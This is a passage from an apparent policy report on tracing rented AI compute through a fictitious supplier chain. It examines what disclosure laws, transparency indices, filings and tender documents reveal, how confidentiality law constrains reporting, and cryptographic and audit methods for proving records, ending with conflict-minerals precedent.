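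Companies are unlikely to fill in the new fields without some pressure. Friedman and Leiserson see a risk in applying it before there is agreement on what an AI bill of materials must contain. Each customer might then demand a different version, giving suppliers reason to oppose the whole idea. But a working group with no deadline can go on for years. Friedman and Leiserson recommend having an open working group settle the fields while publishing a timetable for making the bills compulsory.

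In the meantime, they suggest that contracts and regulations should require companies to keep track of their components internally and answer questions about them. The security standard for payment cards already requires an inventory of custom software and its third-party parts, without prescribing a format. The same approach would suit compute. A law firm's contract could require Hazel to keep a list of everyone it had rented chips from. Hazel wouldn't have to hand over the list, but it would have to answer questions such as whether any of those suppliers was on the US Entity List.

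Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that this arrangement requires the customer to trust what the supplier says. They would rely on contract law and penalties for false claims, perhaps with outside certification. Even an honest answer could be incomplete, since Hazel might name Elm without knowing that the chips belonged to Dogwood.

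## What public sources already reveal

Outsiders can already trace part of the chain without a common format. AI laws require some developers to document the compute they use, and a few publish more than the law requires. Listed companies report on their biggest customers, researchers estimate who owns the world's AI chips, and journalists have found cloud rentals in public tender documents. Nobody produced these sources to track resellers, so each covers only a few links.

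### What AI laws make developers disclose

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed requirements. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which includes a standard *Model Documentation Form*. Developers give part of this information to companies that build on their models. The rest is for national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, but they receive it only if the AI Office requests it and states a legal basis and purpose.

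| Item on the form | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, if the developer modified an existing one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hash or other proof of the model's identity, where available | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training compute | To two significant figures | To the nearest power of ten | No |
| Training time | In days and in chip-days | As a range, such as one to three months | No |
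| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supplier of the compute | Not on the form | Not on the form | Not on the form |

In the earlier example, a developer trained a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days, using 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Office could learn that training took 90 days and 900,000 H100-days, and work out that the chips averaged about 40 per cent of their peak speed. A national authority would learn only that training took one to three months and roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, which is too vague to check.

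The answers would be the same whether one cloud company had supplied all 10,000 chips or four had supplied 2,500 each. Developers who can't estimate their energy use because they lack data from a compute provider have to state what kind of information is missing, but not which provider has it. The AI Office can request any further information it needs for its work, so it could ask for the suppliers' names if it saw a reason to.

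There might be no form in the fictitious chain. The code's documentation measures don't apply to models released under a free and open-source licence that meets certain conditions, unless the models present systemic risk. Fir's downloadable model might be exempt, and Hazel's fine-tuning is far too small to make Hazel a provider.

The public learns very little from the form. Companies that sign the code must publish contact details for requests, but the code only encourages them to consider publishing the documentation.

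US state laws make more information public, but it is mostly about safety. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, as well as reports on each model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments. The framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights. A developer might name its cloud provider there, but neither summary mentions a requirement to do so.

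New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, comes closer to requiring the records needed for tracing. Large frontier developers must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says the statement covers the company's identity and, if it is privately or closely held, its ownership. Such companies must list every entity that owns at least 5 per cent, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. That threshold is much stricter than the 25 per cent in the January 2024 federal proposal for checking cloud customers. A cloud company that had invested in a developer could be listed, but as an owner rather than a supplier.

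The duty to file also depends on a company's size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amended law defines a large frontier developer by revenue instead of compute. A start-up with little revenue could therefore rent enough chips to train a frontier model without having to file the ownership statement. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that a new office within the department can write further rules, though it is unclear whether the office could use them to ask about suppliers.

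The auditors that Illinois' SB 315 requires might learn a supplier's name from a developer's cloud bills, but an audit doesn't by itself make the name public.

### What developers disclose voluntarily

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 pass-or-fail indicators. Nine concern compute. They cover the amount of compute, the hardware, the provider, the length of the training run, the environmental impact and how the developer divides compute among its teams.

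| Developers | Compute indicators satisfied, out of nine |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 4 |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 2 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 1 |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0 |

Nine of the 13 companies named their compute provider, and the other four scored zero. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI earned their only point for naming a provider. Alibaba, Amazon and Google run their own clouds, so their answers revealed little.

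OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero even though their main suppliers are publicly known. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that OpenAI rented compute from Microsoft, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. But Wan and colleagues asked about each company's flagship model, which was o3 for OpenAI and Claude 4 for Anthropic. Knowing that Anthropic rents from two clouds doesn't show whether it trained Claude 4 on Amazon's, Google's or both.

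Poor searching probably doesn't explain the low scores. Six of the companies, including Anthropic, did not submit reports, so Wan and colleagues compiled the information themselves and had an AI agent search for more. The agent found extra material on how people use the models, but almost nothing new on the data, compute and other resources used to build them. For each company, it added information on at most one of the 34 indicators in that group.

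The average compute score rose from 17 per cent in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) to 51 per cent in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), then fell to 26 per cent in 2025. The average score for all 100 indicators also rose and then fell, from 37 to 58 to 41. In 2024, six companies gave new information about how much compute they had used, and three about who owned the hardware. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its model that year, but gave no such figure for its 2025 model.

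The fall is partly due to a change in which companies took part. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024 but seven did in 2025, and Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. The researchers also revised most of the indicators, though they barely changed the compute ones. A fairer comparison uses the six companies in all three editions. Their average compute score fell from 14 per cent in 2023 to 11 per cent in 2025, so they did not become more open about compute over two years of scoring.

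IBM and Writer show that a developer can disclose everything on the list, but their models are cheap by frontier standards. IBM estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclose least about the models thought to have used the most compute. They suggest that companies building at that scale see their computing power as a competitive advantage, which would give the companies with the most compute to trace the strongest reason not to disclose it.

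More developers, seven of the 13, disclose which other models theirs came from, such as a teacher model used for distillation.

### Company filings and announced contracts

Companies listed in the United States must disclose when one customer provides at least 10 per cent of their revenue, but accounting rules don't require them to name the customer. CoreWeave named Microsoft as its largest customer in its 2025 share prospectus, but Nvidia usually identifies its largest direct customers only by letters. Because Nvidia sells largely through server makers and distributors, "Customer A" may be a company that assembles servers rather than one that runs them.

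Suppose Dogwood were listed, charged everyone the same price and had only the two customers in the fictitious chain. Fir's 600 chips for 90 days come to 54,000 chip-days, and Elm's 400 chips for a year come to 146,000. Dogwood's annual report would show one customer with 27 per cent of revenue and another with 73 per cent. A reader could probably guess that the smaller customer was Fir if Fir had announced the deal, but Elm, the larger customer, might appear only as a letter.

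Hazel would not appear even if Elm were listed too. At $3 per chip-hour, Hazel pays about $46,000 for its ten days, less than 1 per cent of the annual revenue Elm needs to cover its rent. The 10 per cent rule is meant to warn investors when a company depends on a few buyers, and small customers don't create that risk.

Large developers also announce some of their supply contracts. In 2025, OpenAI announced agreements with CoreWeave, Oracle and Amazon, and Anthropic announced agreements with Google and Microsoft. These announcements can reveal a supply relationship years before the chips are running. They are less useful for measuring compute, because a headline figure in dollars or gigawatts may cover several years, include options and depend on buildings that don't exist yet. A contract's value also doesn't show which models the chips will train.

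### Estimating ownership from outside

Epoch AI tries to work out the world's total AI computing capacity from financial reports and analysts' estimates, because exact chip sales numbers are often unavailable. Its January 2026 chip sales data put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). This unit compares a chip's peak speed with that of an H100, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3.

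Dividing the chips among owners requires different evidence for different companies. The researchers use capital spending to help divide Nvidia's sales among the five largest buyers. For xAI, Epoch AI starts from the capacity of its operating data centres, and for Chinese customers it starts from Nvidia's reported revenue. Estimating chip numbers from a site's capacity has the same weakness as estimating them from an electricity meter, though it is less serious if the company has announced which chips the site contains.

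The ownership data cover chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, but not the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch AI considers this a small omission because Meta and Microsoft make far fewer chips than Google and Amazon do. By this count, Google held the most compute at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its newsletter gives the share as about two-thirds, up from around 60 per cent. Rounding or a revision of the data could explain the difference, and the conclusion about concentration is the same either way. But an estimate that is good enough for studying market power can still be useless for finding a particular cluster. Four percentage points of 15 million H100-equivalents is 600,000 H100s, nearly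 800 times the number that triggers a licence under the US rule of November 2026.

Ownership data also don't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI points out that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. In September 2026, it also began publishing estimates of the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and running models (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). The ownership and use datasets overlap, because a chip that Microsoft owns and OpenAI rents belongs in both. Together they show roughly how much compute the biggest owners and users have, but they don't cover smaller users.

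The remaining owners are harder to identify. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the category "Other" for buyers that are not among the largest cloud companies, frontier developers or Chinese customers, which could easily include a private neocloud like Dogwood. If Dogwood bought another 1,000 chips, or sold half its chips to a smuggler, the published totals would look the same.

### What Chinese tender documents showed

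Tender documents can reveal links that estimates miss. In August 2024, *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* (Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024), a Reuters article, reported that state-linked Chinese organisations were using foreign cloud services to reach advanced US chips and AI models. The reporters examined more than 50 tender documents posted on public Chinese databases over the previous year and found that at least 11 organisations had sought restricted US technology or cloud services.

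Four of the 11 named Amazon Web Services as a provider but went through Chinese intermediaries, according to StratNews Global's *Chinese Firms Access US Chips and AI via Amazon Cloud*. Shenzhen University, for example, spent 199,804 yuan (about $28,000) on access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips in Amazon's cloud. It bought this access through Yunda Technology, according to the technology news site Verdict. The documents therefore named the final user, the reseller, the cloud provider and the chips, which is more than any single company in the fictitious chain would normally know.

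The rentals did not break the US export rules of the time. Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud* quotes Amazon as saying that its cloud business complied with all applicable US laws. At Elm's invented price of $3 per chip-hour, Shenzhen University's $28,000 purchase would cover about 13 chips for a month, far below the November 2026 rule's threshold of roughly 758 H100s. Anyone relying on licence applications would probably never have learned of the purchase.

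Researchers have also used procurement documents to trace hardware. C4ADS (2024) reviewed more than 100,000 of them for a New York Times investigation and identified 12 state-affiliated organisations in China that had bought restricted Nvidia chips after the export controls of October 2022.

The method works only for buyers that publish tenders. Universities and state institutes often do, but a private developer such as Moonshot can negotiate a lease without one. A tender may also describe what an organisation wanted rather than what it used. Once buyers know that foreign journalists read these databases, they can leave out the name of the chip or the cloud provider. The 2024 findings are good evidence that such resale took place, but the number of cases can't be used to estimate the size of the whole market.

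### Which links an outsider could find

In the fictitious chain, Alder and Dogwood are listed on US stock exchanges, Fir is a well-known developer, and the other companies are private. The table shows what a patient researcher could find without access to confidential files.

| Link | Likely public source | What the researcher could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Alder to Birch | Alder's annual report | That Alder has a large customer, perhaps without Birch's name |
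| Birch to Dogwood | Dogwood's capital spending and announcements | Roughly how many chips Dogwood bought |
| Cedar to Dogwood | Announcements and local news | Perhaps the building, but not which servers are inside |
| Dogwood to Fir | An announcement of the contract | Fir's name, and perhaps the contract's value |
| Dogwood to Elm | Dogwood's annual report | That one customer provides 73 per cent of revenue, perhaps without Elm's name |
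| Elm to Hazel | None, unless Hazel is a public body that publishes tenders | Probably nothing |
| Fir to Hazel | Hazel's description of its model, if it publishes one | The name of the base model |
| Hazel to Gorse | None, unless Hazel names its host | Probably nothing |

Public sources mostly reveal links between large companies that are listed or have announced their deals. Outsiders can rarely identify the customers of private resellers, the tenants behind a colocation contract or the chips that a small fine-tuner rented. Much of this compute may come in small amounts, but private companies can also be very large, as Megaspeed was. Outsiders estimated its imports from trade records but could not tell from them who used the chips.

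## Commercial confidentiality and ways to disclose within it

Most of the names missing from public sources are in some company's files. Elm knows that it rented 64 chips to Hazel but doesn't publish this because its contract may forbid disclosure, rivals could use the information, and no law requires it to publish. Few companies would willingly adopt a record format that ignored these concerns, but companies also have reasons to exaggerate them.

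### What companies want to keep secret, and why

Competitors and customers can profit from knowing some facts about a company's business. Elm pays Dogwood $2 per chip-hour and charges Hazel $3, and Hazel would bargain harder if it knew. Utilisation, the share of time that chips are busy, is also sensitive. Elm's records account for only 39,360 of its 96,000 chip-hours during Hazel's rental. If the rest were idle, 59 per cent of Elm's capacity would be unsold, and a customer who found out would expect a discount. Elm's customer list is just as sensitive, because Dogwood could use it to poach customers.

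Developers worry more about revealing their training plans. Suppose a rival learned that Fir had leased 600 chips for 90 days. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips can do about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Training compute (C) is roughly 6 × parameters (P) × training tokens (D). If Fir followed a common rule of thumb and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, then C ≈ 120 × P², and the model would have about 124 billion parameters. The rival would also know roughly when training would end, and could bring forward its own release.

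Disclosing other facts creates a security risk. Knowing which racks hold an unreleased model's weights could help a thief or a hostile government. Disclosing the building's address would help them less, because a large data centre needs planning permission and a power line and is already hard to hide.

Privacy concerns customers more than sellers. The US proposal of January 2024 would have made cloud companies collect telephone numbers and IP addresses even from very small foreign customers, some of whom would have been individuals. Governments also rent compute, and a foreign ministry might well object to US officials seeing how much it uses. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight of compute providers could affect US companies' ability to sell abroad, including to foreign public bodies.

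Some companies cite commercial confidentiality when they only want to avoid questions. A neocloud with mostly Chinese customers, for example, may be acting lawfully but still fear losing its lenders, and it will probably present that fear as a confidentiality concern. One way to distinguish this from a concern about trade secrets is to ask whether the company would give the same facts to a regulator that can't pass them on. Worries about prices and customer lists should then mostly disappear, so a company that still refuses is probably worried about the regulator itself, though it may also doubt that the regulator can keep hackers out.

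### What the law protects

Hosting contracts typically require each side to keep the other's information confidential, sometimes including the existence of the contract. They usually allow exceptions for information that is already public, disclosures to advisers and lenders, and disclosures required by law. The last exception may not cover the customer checks in the US rule of November 2026, because when Birch asks Dogwood who its customers are, the request comes from a supplier with no legal power to demand an answer. If Dogwood's contract with Elm forbids it to answer, its silence is still a red flag under the rule, according to National Law Review.

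Trade-secret law in both the EU and the United States protects information that is not generally known, that is valuable because it is secret, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Elm's customer list probably qualifies, but a lease that both parties have announced does not. These laws mainly deal with theft and unauthorised disclosure, and generally don't stop an authority from obtaining a secret under another law.

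The EU's AI Act adds duties for the officials who receive such information. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, from the Act's preamble, states that everyone involved in applying the Act should protect trade secrets and confidential business information, as well as the Act's effective implementation. Article 78 contains the binding duty. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies because it permits disclosure only where "strictly necessary", which the Act doesn't define, while a company can claim a trade secret with little evidence. Article 78 also provides that confidentiality must not hinder effective enforcement. The criticism dates from July 2025, a year before the Commission could fine model providers, so it is more a forecast than a finding about how companies have used Article 78.

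US export filings have stronger protection. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement*, a section of the 2018 export-control act, requires officials to withhold them from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce decides release is in the national interest. The protection covers licence applications and anything companies submit under a reporting requirement, so a researcher who requested the monthly reports on chip shipments to Malaysia would almost certainly get nothing. *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), from the D.C. Circuit appeals court, upheld a similar refusal under an earlier law. In another case, which Justia reproduces, the Commerce Department had declined even to identify licence holders, arguing that their names, together with other available information, could reveal competitively significant facts.

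This secrecy has exceptions. The chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can request any of the filings, though the committee can publish confidential ones only if the full committee decides that withholding them is against the national interest. Another provision, in CustomsMobile's copy of the US Code, describes a report, apparently for congressional committees, that lists the applicant, item, end user, estimated value and decision for each licence application, along with the results of end-use checks. The confidentiality rule restricts only the government, so Birch could publish its own monthly reports if its contracts allowed it.

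Anyone can file a freedom-of-information request for other federal records, but the law exempts confidential commercial information. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Argus Leader*, quoted by the law firm Troutman, information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court rejected an older test that required substantial competitive harm.

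The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US-listed companies, has moved the same way. Listed companies must file their most important contracts but may black out some terms. The SEC's *New Rules and Procedures for Exhibits Containing Immaterial, Competitively Harmful Information* (2019) allowed this if a term was immaterial to investors and publishing it would cause competitive harm. The SEC's later *Confidential Treatment Applications Submitted Pursuant to Rules 406 and 24b-2* requires only that the term be immaterial and that the company customarily and actually treat it as private. The SEC can still ask for the full text. Dogwood could probably black out Elm's hourly price, but it would struggle to argue that the name of a customer providing 73 per cent of its revenue was immaterial.

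A company can go a long way towards meeting either US test just by being consistently secretive, and neither test helps much in deciding whether publishing a fact would do damage.

Competition law creates a different problem, because it can prohibit companies from sharing information they would be happy to share. If every neocloud could see its rivals' current prices and idle capacity, they could all raise prices without meeting. This risk comes from databases that rivals can search, not from reports to a regulator. US antitrust agencies used to regard a survey of health care prices as safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five companies, none contributing more than a quarter. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023, so meeting its conditions no longer guarantees safety from prosecution, but they are still a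 sensible starting point for publishing figures on compute.

### Malaysia's missing customer lists

In November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry still had no details of data centres' Chinese customers, which the analyst Royce Tan attributed partly to confidentiality agreements. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Malaysian regulations did not require data centres to reveal their end users. People in the industry estimated that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity served the Chinese market, but the ministry could not check this estimate because it had no list of customers.

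The ministry also seemed unsure of its grounds for asking. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that trade minister Johari said on 12 November that he couldn't see which law would justify an investigation if Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, had bought GPUs to use in data centres. Malaysia did already require permits to export advanced US chips. The Jakarta Post says this requirement began in July 2025, so the date of July 2026 in The Straits Times' version of the same article is probably a mistake.

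Suppliers and lenders were better informed. Nvidia required its cloud partners to provide some know-your-customer information. The data-centre company DayOne told its lenders that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, according to The Straits Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs*. It had begun contacting them on 24 November, immediately after the United States put Megaspeed on the Entity List. The public learned of Speedmatrix's 18-megawatt rental only because unnamed people told Bloomberg about it. Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, had removed Megaspeed in February, and US banks that had lent to its Malaysian site then tightened the wording of their loan documents. A bank can refuse to lend to a company that won't answer its questions, but the ministry had no comparable threat.

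Secrecy can also hurt the company that keeps it. YTL Power, a Malaysian group with a data centre in Johor, lost an eighth of its market value, about 5.5 billion ringgit ($1.3 billion), in the week of 10 November as investors tried to guess how much of its business came from Megaspeed. Some of that fall probably reflected the wider threat of US controls, but investors would have had less to guess if they had known each tenant's share of the site.

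Outsiders found some of the missing names anyway. *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips* summarises a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at YTL's site. The report was based on five people familiar with the arrangement. The intelligence firm Infrawatch found that computer systems connected to YTL's network there carried Alibaba's name. This supports the claim that Alibaba was involved, but doesn't show how many chips it used. According to Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China*, YTL called the reports "completely untrue". It said it provided space, power, cooling and connectivity to multiple global customers, including large US cloud companies, and that the new US rule did not affect this service. A tenant receiving that service could still have used the chips for Alibaba.

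Tan thought the risk was concentrated in sites with many GPUs and in colocation arrangements that used advanced US-controlled chips. The confidential reporting mechanism he proposed could therefore start there and leave out most ordinary data centres. In the fictitious chain, though, a report from Cedar would name only Dogwood, so the mechanism would have to cover tenants and resellers as well as landlords to reach Hazel.

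Governments also withhold information from one another. Singapore's authorities said on 12 November that they had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States in a 2025 investigation that included Megaspeed. Confidential national registers would not solve this unless officials could legally share the contents with other governments.

### Which secrets last

Companies often announce the kinds of facts that they elsewhere call confidential. OpenAI has named several of its compute suppliers, CoreWeave has named Microsoft as its largest customer, and YTL announced its partnership with Nvidia in December 2023. These examples make it hard to argue that a large customer's name is always too sensitive to publish. But companies announce deals when it suits their business, so the examples don't prove that every such fact is harmless.

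Most competitive secrets also lose value with time. The periods below are rough judgements.

| Fact | Already public? | When secrecy loses most of its competitive value |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a large customer | Often, in announcements | When either side announces the deal |
| Name of a small customer | Rarely | When the rental ends, unless the customer is likely to return |
| Price | List prices are, negotiated prices rarely | After the next round of negotiations |
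| Capacity of a site | Often, in megawatts | When the site opens |
| Utilisation | Rarely | Within months |
| Address of a building | Usually | It has little to lose |
| Size and dates of a training run | Sometimes, after release | When the model comes out |

A rival that learned about Fir's lease during training could estimate the model's size. Once Fir releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can count the parameters, so publishing the lease a year later would reveal much less.

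Reputational harm can last longer. DayOne's planned US share sale is on hold, and people familiar with the company told Bloomberg that it would have to cut all links to Megaspeed to persuade investors to reconsider. Delaying disclosure by six months would protect DayOne's prices but not its reputation. Whether the law should protect a company from such harm is a question about accountability rather than trade secrets.

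Ownership is often public already. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) found Speedmatrix's parent in Malaysian company filings. But such filings don't always identify the ultimate owner. Megaspeed listed MSFusion, another company on the US blacklist, as a wholly owned subsidiary in 2024, and by 2026 MSFusion's sole shareholder was WFCT Cayman Holdings. A reader would need Cayman Islands records to learn who owned that company.

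### Giving different readers different amounts

The most familiar remedy is tiered access, in which each type of reader sees only certain fields. US export filings and the EU's model documentation form both work this way, and the EU form gives national authorities rougher figures than it gives the AI Office. Margoni and King (2026) describe Article 53 of the AI Act, the basis for that form, as a "tiered transparency architecture" and study how to reconcile it with trade secrets.

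Tiers could also help with the customer checks between companies. Dogwood needs to know the total TPP that covered companies receive through Elm, but it doesn't need their names. Elm could report 1.01 million TPP, the total for Hazel's 64 chips, and give Hazel's name only to BIS. But the seller must still hold records of the data centre's checks, so it might not accept the total alone. BIS would have to say whether that was enough.

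Tiered access doesn't ensure that companies' filings are accurate, so the authority still has to check them. It requires little more work from companies than ordinary reporting. The greater burden is on the authority, which has to protect a database that spies and competitors would both like to read. Governments already run systems like this, so no new technology is necessary.

Delay and aggregation make records safer to publish. If Dogwood publishes yearly totals six months after the year ends, the figures covering Fir's 90-day lease will be at least six months old. Researchers could still use them to study market power, but they would come too late to help an export-control official find a current violation.

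A total can still reveal its parts. Suppose Dogwood's only customers are Elm and Fir, and it announces that customers lease all 1,000 of its chips. Elm can subtract its own 400 and learn that Fir leases 600. A monthly national total can likewise reveal a neocloud's size if it jumps by 1,000 chips in the month the neocloud opens. Combining figures from at least five companies and publishing less often reduces the risk. This costs little, and statistical offices have long experience with the problem, but readers have to trust whoever added up the figures.

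An independent auditor can read the confidential records and publish only a conclusion. The auditor might check whether the same 96,000 chip-hours appear in Dogwood's lease and Elm's customer log, and verify the parent companies of a sample of customers. The public statement would say whether the records agreed, without giving names or prices. Its reliability depends on the auditor's competence, access and independence. An auditor whom Elm chooses and pays has some reason to avoid awkward questions, so a regulator could appoint the auditor instead.

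Auditing is expensive for a small reseller because it requires human labor. The profession is old, and many cloud companies already pay for security audits. But auditors need accounting rules to test records against, and there are no such rules for compute yet.

### Proving a record without showing it

Cryptography can reduce how much readers have to take on trust. In a cryptographic commitment, a company publishes a short string that fixes the content of a record without revealing it. In the simplest version,

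c = hash(x, r)

where x is the record, r is a long random number and c is the published string. Elm could publish c on the day that Hazel's rental ended and keep x and r private. If investigators later demanded the record, Elm would give them both, and they could recalculate the hash to check that Elm had not changed anything since.

The random number r prevents guessing. Elm sells at most about 3.5 million chip-hours a year, so without r, a rival that suspected Hazel was a customer could hash every possible number of hours in seconds and see which one matched. With a long enough r, there are too many possibilities to try.

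Elm can publish one string for all its rentals instead of one for each. It hashes its records in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one string is left, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 records. To open a single record later, Elm reveals that record, its random number and ten hashes, and the other 1,023 records stay secret.

A commitment proves that Elm had fixed the record by a certain date, but not that the record was true. Elm can also refuse to open the commitment or leave out a rental, so a law would have to require both complete entries and disclosure on demand. Commitments cost almost nothing, and the method is mature. Browsers already use public logs with this structure to catch fraudulent website certificates. Compute records would still need a common format and an organisation to keep the published strings.

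Another type of commitment allows sums to be checked:

C = gˣ × hʳ

Here g and h are fixed public values from a mathematical system in which nobody can feasibly work back from C to x. Multiplying two commitments adds the hidden numbers, because the exponents add. Elm could commit separately to 15,360 chip-hours for Hazel, 24,000 for Gorse and 56,640 idle. A checker would multiply the three commitments, and Elm would reveal only the sum of its random numbers. The checker could then confirm that the total is 96,000, the same as in Dogwood's lease, without learning how Elm had divided it.

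Elm could cheat by committing to a negative number, such as −20,000 hours for a customer that doesn't exist, which would make room for 20,000 extra hours elsewhere. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else, prevents this. Elm would write each number in binary, commit to each of its 17 digits, and prove that every digit is either 0 or 1, so that the number must be between 0 and 131,071. In the simplest proofs of this kind, a false claim has a 50% chance of passing each random challenge, so its chance of passing 20 is below one in a million.

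Dogwood could use the same method to prove that covered companies received no more than 12,000,000 TPP, without naming any customer. The proof would cover only the arithmetic, so if Hazel had lied about its parent company, the proof's conclusion could be wrong even though the proof was valid. Someone would first have to check each customer's parent company, perhaps an auditor who then signed each entry.

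With the methods known so far, zero-knowledge proofs are practical for accounts of compute but not for frontier training itself. Proofs about sums and limits are small and quick, and software for them exists. Proving that a whole training run took place as described is far harder, because the proof has to account for every step. If the proof took 1,000 times as much computation as the job, proving Hazel's ten-day job would take about 27 years on the same chips.

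Attestation, in which the chip itself signs a statement, addresses false entries more directly. Nvidia's free integrity check is an example, but it doesn't identify the customer or the job.

Confidential computing goes further, because the hardware isolates a job from the machine's owner and can sign a hash of the software it loaded. Hazel could use this to show that a particular training program ran on Dogwood's chips, without Elm seeing the data or the model. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that, with more research, providers might offer services that let customers prove what data they had trained on, or whether they had run a particular safety evaluation.

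The reader of an attestation must trust the chip maker's keys and assume that nobody with physical access to the machine has extracted them. Somebody must also have checked that the training program counts compute correctly, because the signature only shows which program ran. Hazel would need chips that support attestation, and using it might slow training somewhat. Tools for signing a chip's own state are commercially available in 2026, but tools for signing a complete account of a training job are less developed.

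### Who could see each field

The table below shows one way to divide the record of Hazel's job. It assumes that the regulator has a duty of secrecy and appoints the auditor, and that the public sees yearly figures after six months. Records of small rentals like Hazel's would stay with the companies unless the regulator asked for them, and a published commitment would stop anyone from rewriting them. The table omits prices because tracing doesn't require them. The public column is deliberately limited, partly because European judges have restricted public access to ownership registers and a US court has treated one supply-chain disclosure as compelled speech.

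| Field | Companies that see it | Regulator | Auditor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record number, version, date and signature | The parties to each entry | Yes | Yes | A commitment to the record |
| Chip models and serial numbers | Alder, Birch and Dogwood | Yes | Yes | Totals by model, for at least five companies together |
| Building | Cedar and Dogwood | Full address | Yes | Region |
| Lease number and dates | Dogwood and Elm | Yes | Yes | No |
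| Rental number and dates | Elm and Hazel | Large rentals routinely, others on request | Yes | No |
| Chip-hours | Elm and Hazel | Large rentals routinely, others on request | Yes | Totals, for at least five companies together |
| FLOP and how Hazel counted them | Hazel | Large training runs routinely, others on request | Yes | Nearest power of ten, after the model's release |
| Final user and its ultimate parent | Elm and Hazel; Dogwood sees only the TPP going to covered companies | Large rentals routinely, others on request | Yes | No, unless Hazel announces it |
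| Hash of the base model | Fir, Hazel and Gorse | On request | Yes | Yes, after the altered model's release |
| Hash of the altered model | Hazel and Gorse | On request | Yes | Yes, after release |

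## What tracing minerals, diamonds and medicines has shown

Governments have already made other industries keep records of this kind. A 2010 US law covers four minerals from central Africa, an international scheme has covered rough diamonds since 2003, and a 2013 US law covers prescription medicines. Filings and certificates show how far companies complied, but separate evidence is needed to establish whether militias earned less money or patients received fewer fake medicines.

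### Conflict minerals

Tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold go into capacitors, solder and other parts of electronic products. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) have made money by taxing the mining and trade of these minerals. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law, therefore required the SEC to make companies disclose their use of these "conflict minerals".

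*Conflict Minerals* (2024) describes the steps companies follow. It is a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. A company first decides whether its products need any of the four minerals. If they do, it makes a reasonable inquiry into the minerals' country of origin, usually by asking its suppliers. If the minerals may have come from the DRC or a neighbouring country, and not from scrap, the company must investigate their source and chain of custody and report what it finds. Companies have filed every year since 2014.

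A phone maker may be many tiers away from any mine, but most of the metal it uses has passed through a much smaller number of smelters and refiners, which GAO calls "choke points". Metal from different mines looks the same after smelting, but an auditor at a smelter can check where it buys its ore, so the phone maker mainly has to find out which smelters its suppliers use. Many companies rely on supplier surveys, smelter audits and schemes that trace ore from the mine, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* report on 2022 filings.

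Industry programmes do most of the checking. GAO recommended in 2016 that the Commerce Department assess the accuracy of private audits under the law, but Commerce had not done so by February 2023. Since April 2017, SEC staff have declined to recommend enforcement against companies that don't investigate source and custody. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) reports that this was still their position, though companies must still carry out the simpler inquiry into the country of origin. Kavanagh writes in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that a company that discovers its purchases supported the conflict faces no sanction and only has to report the fact.

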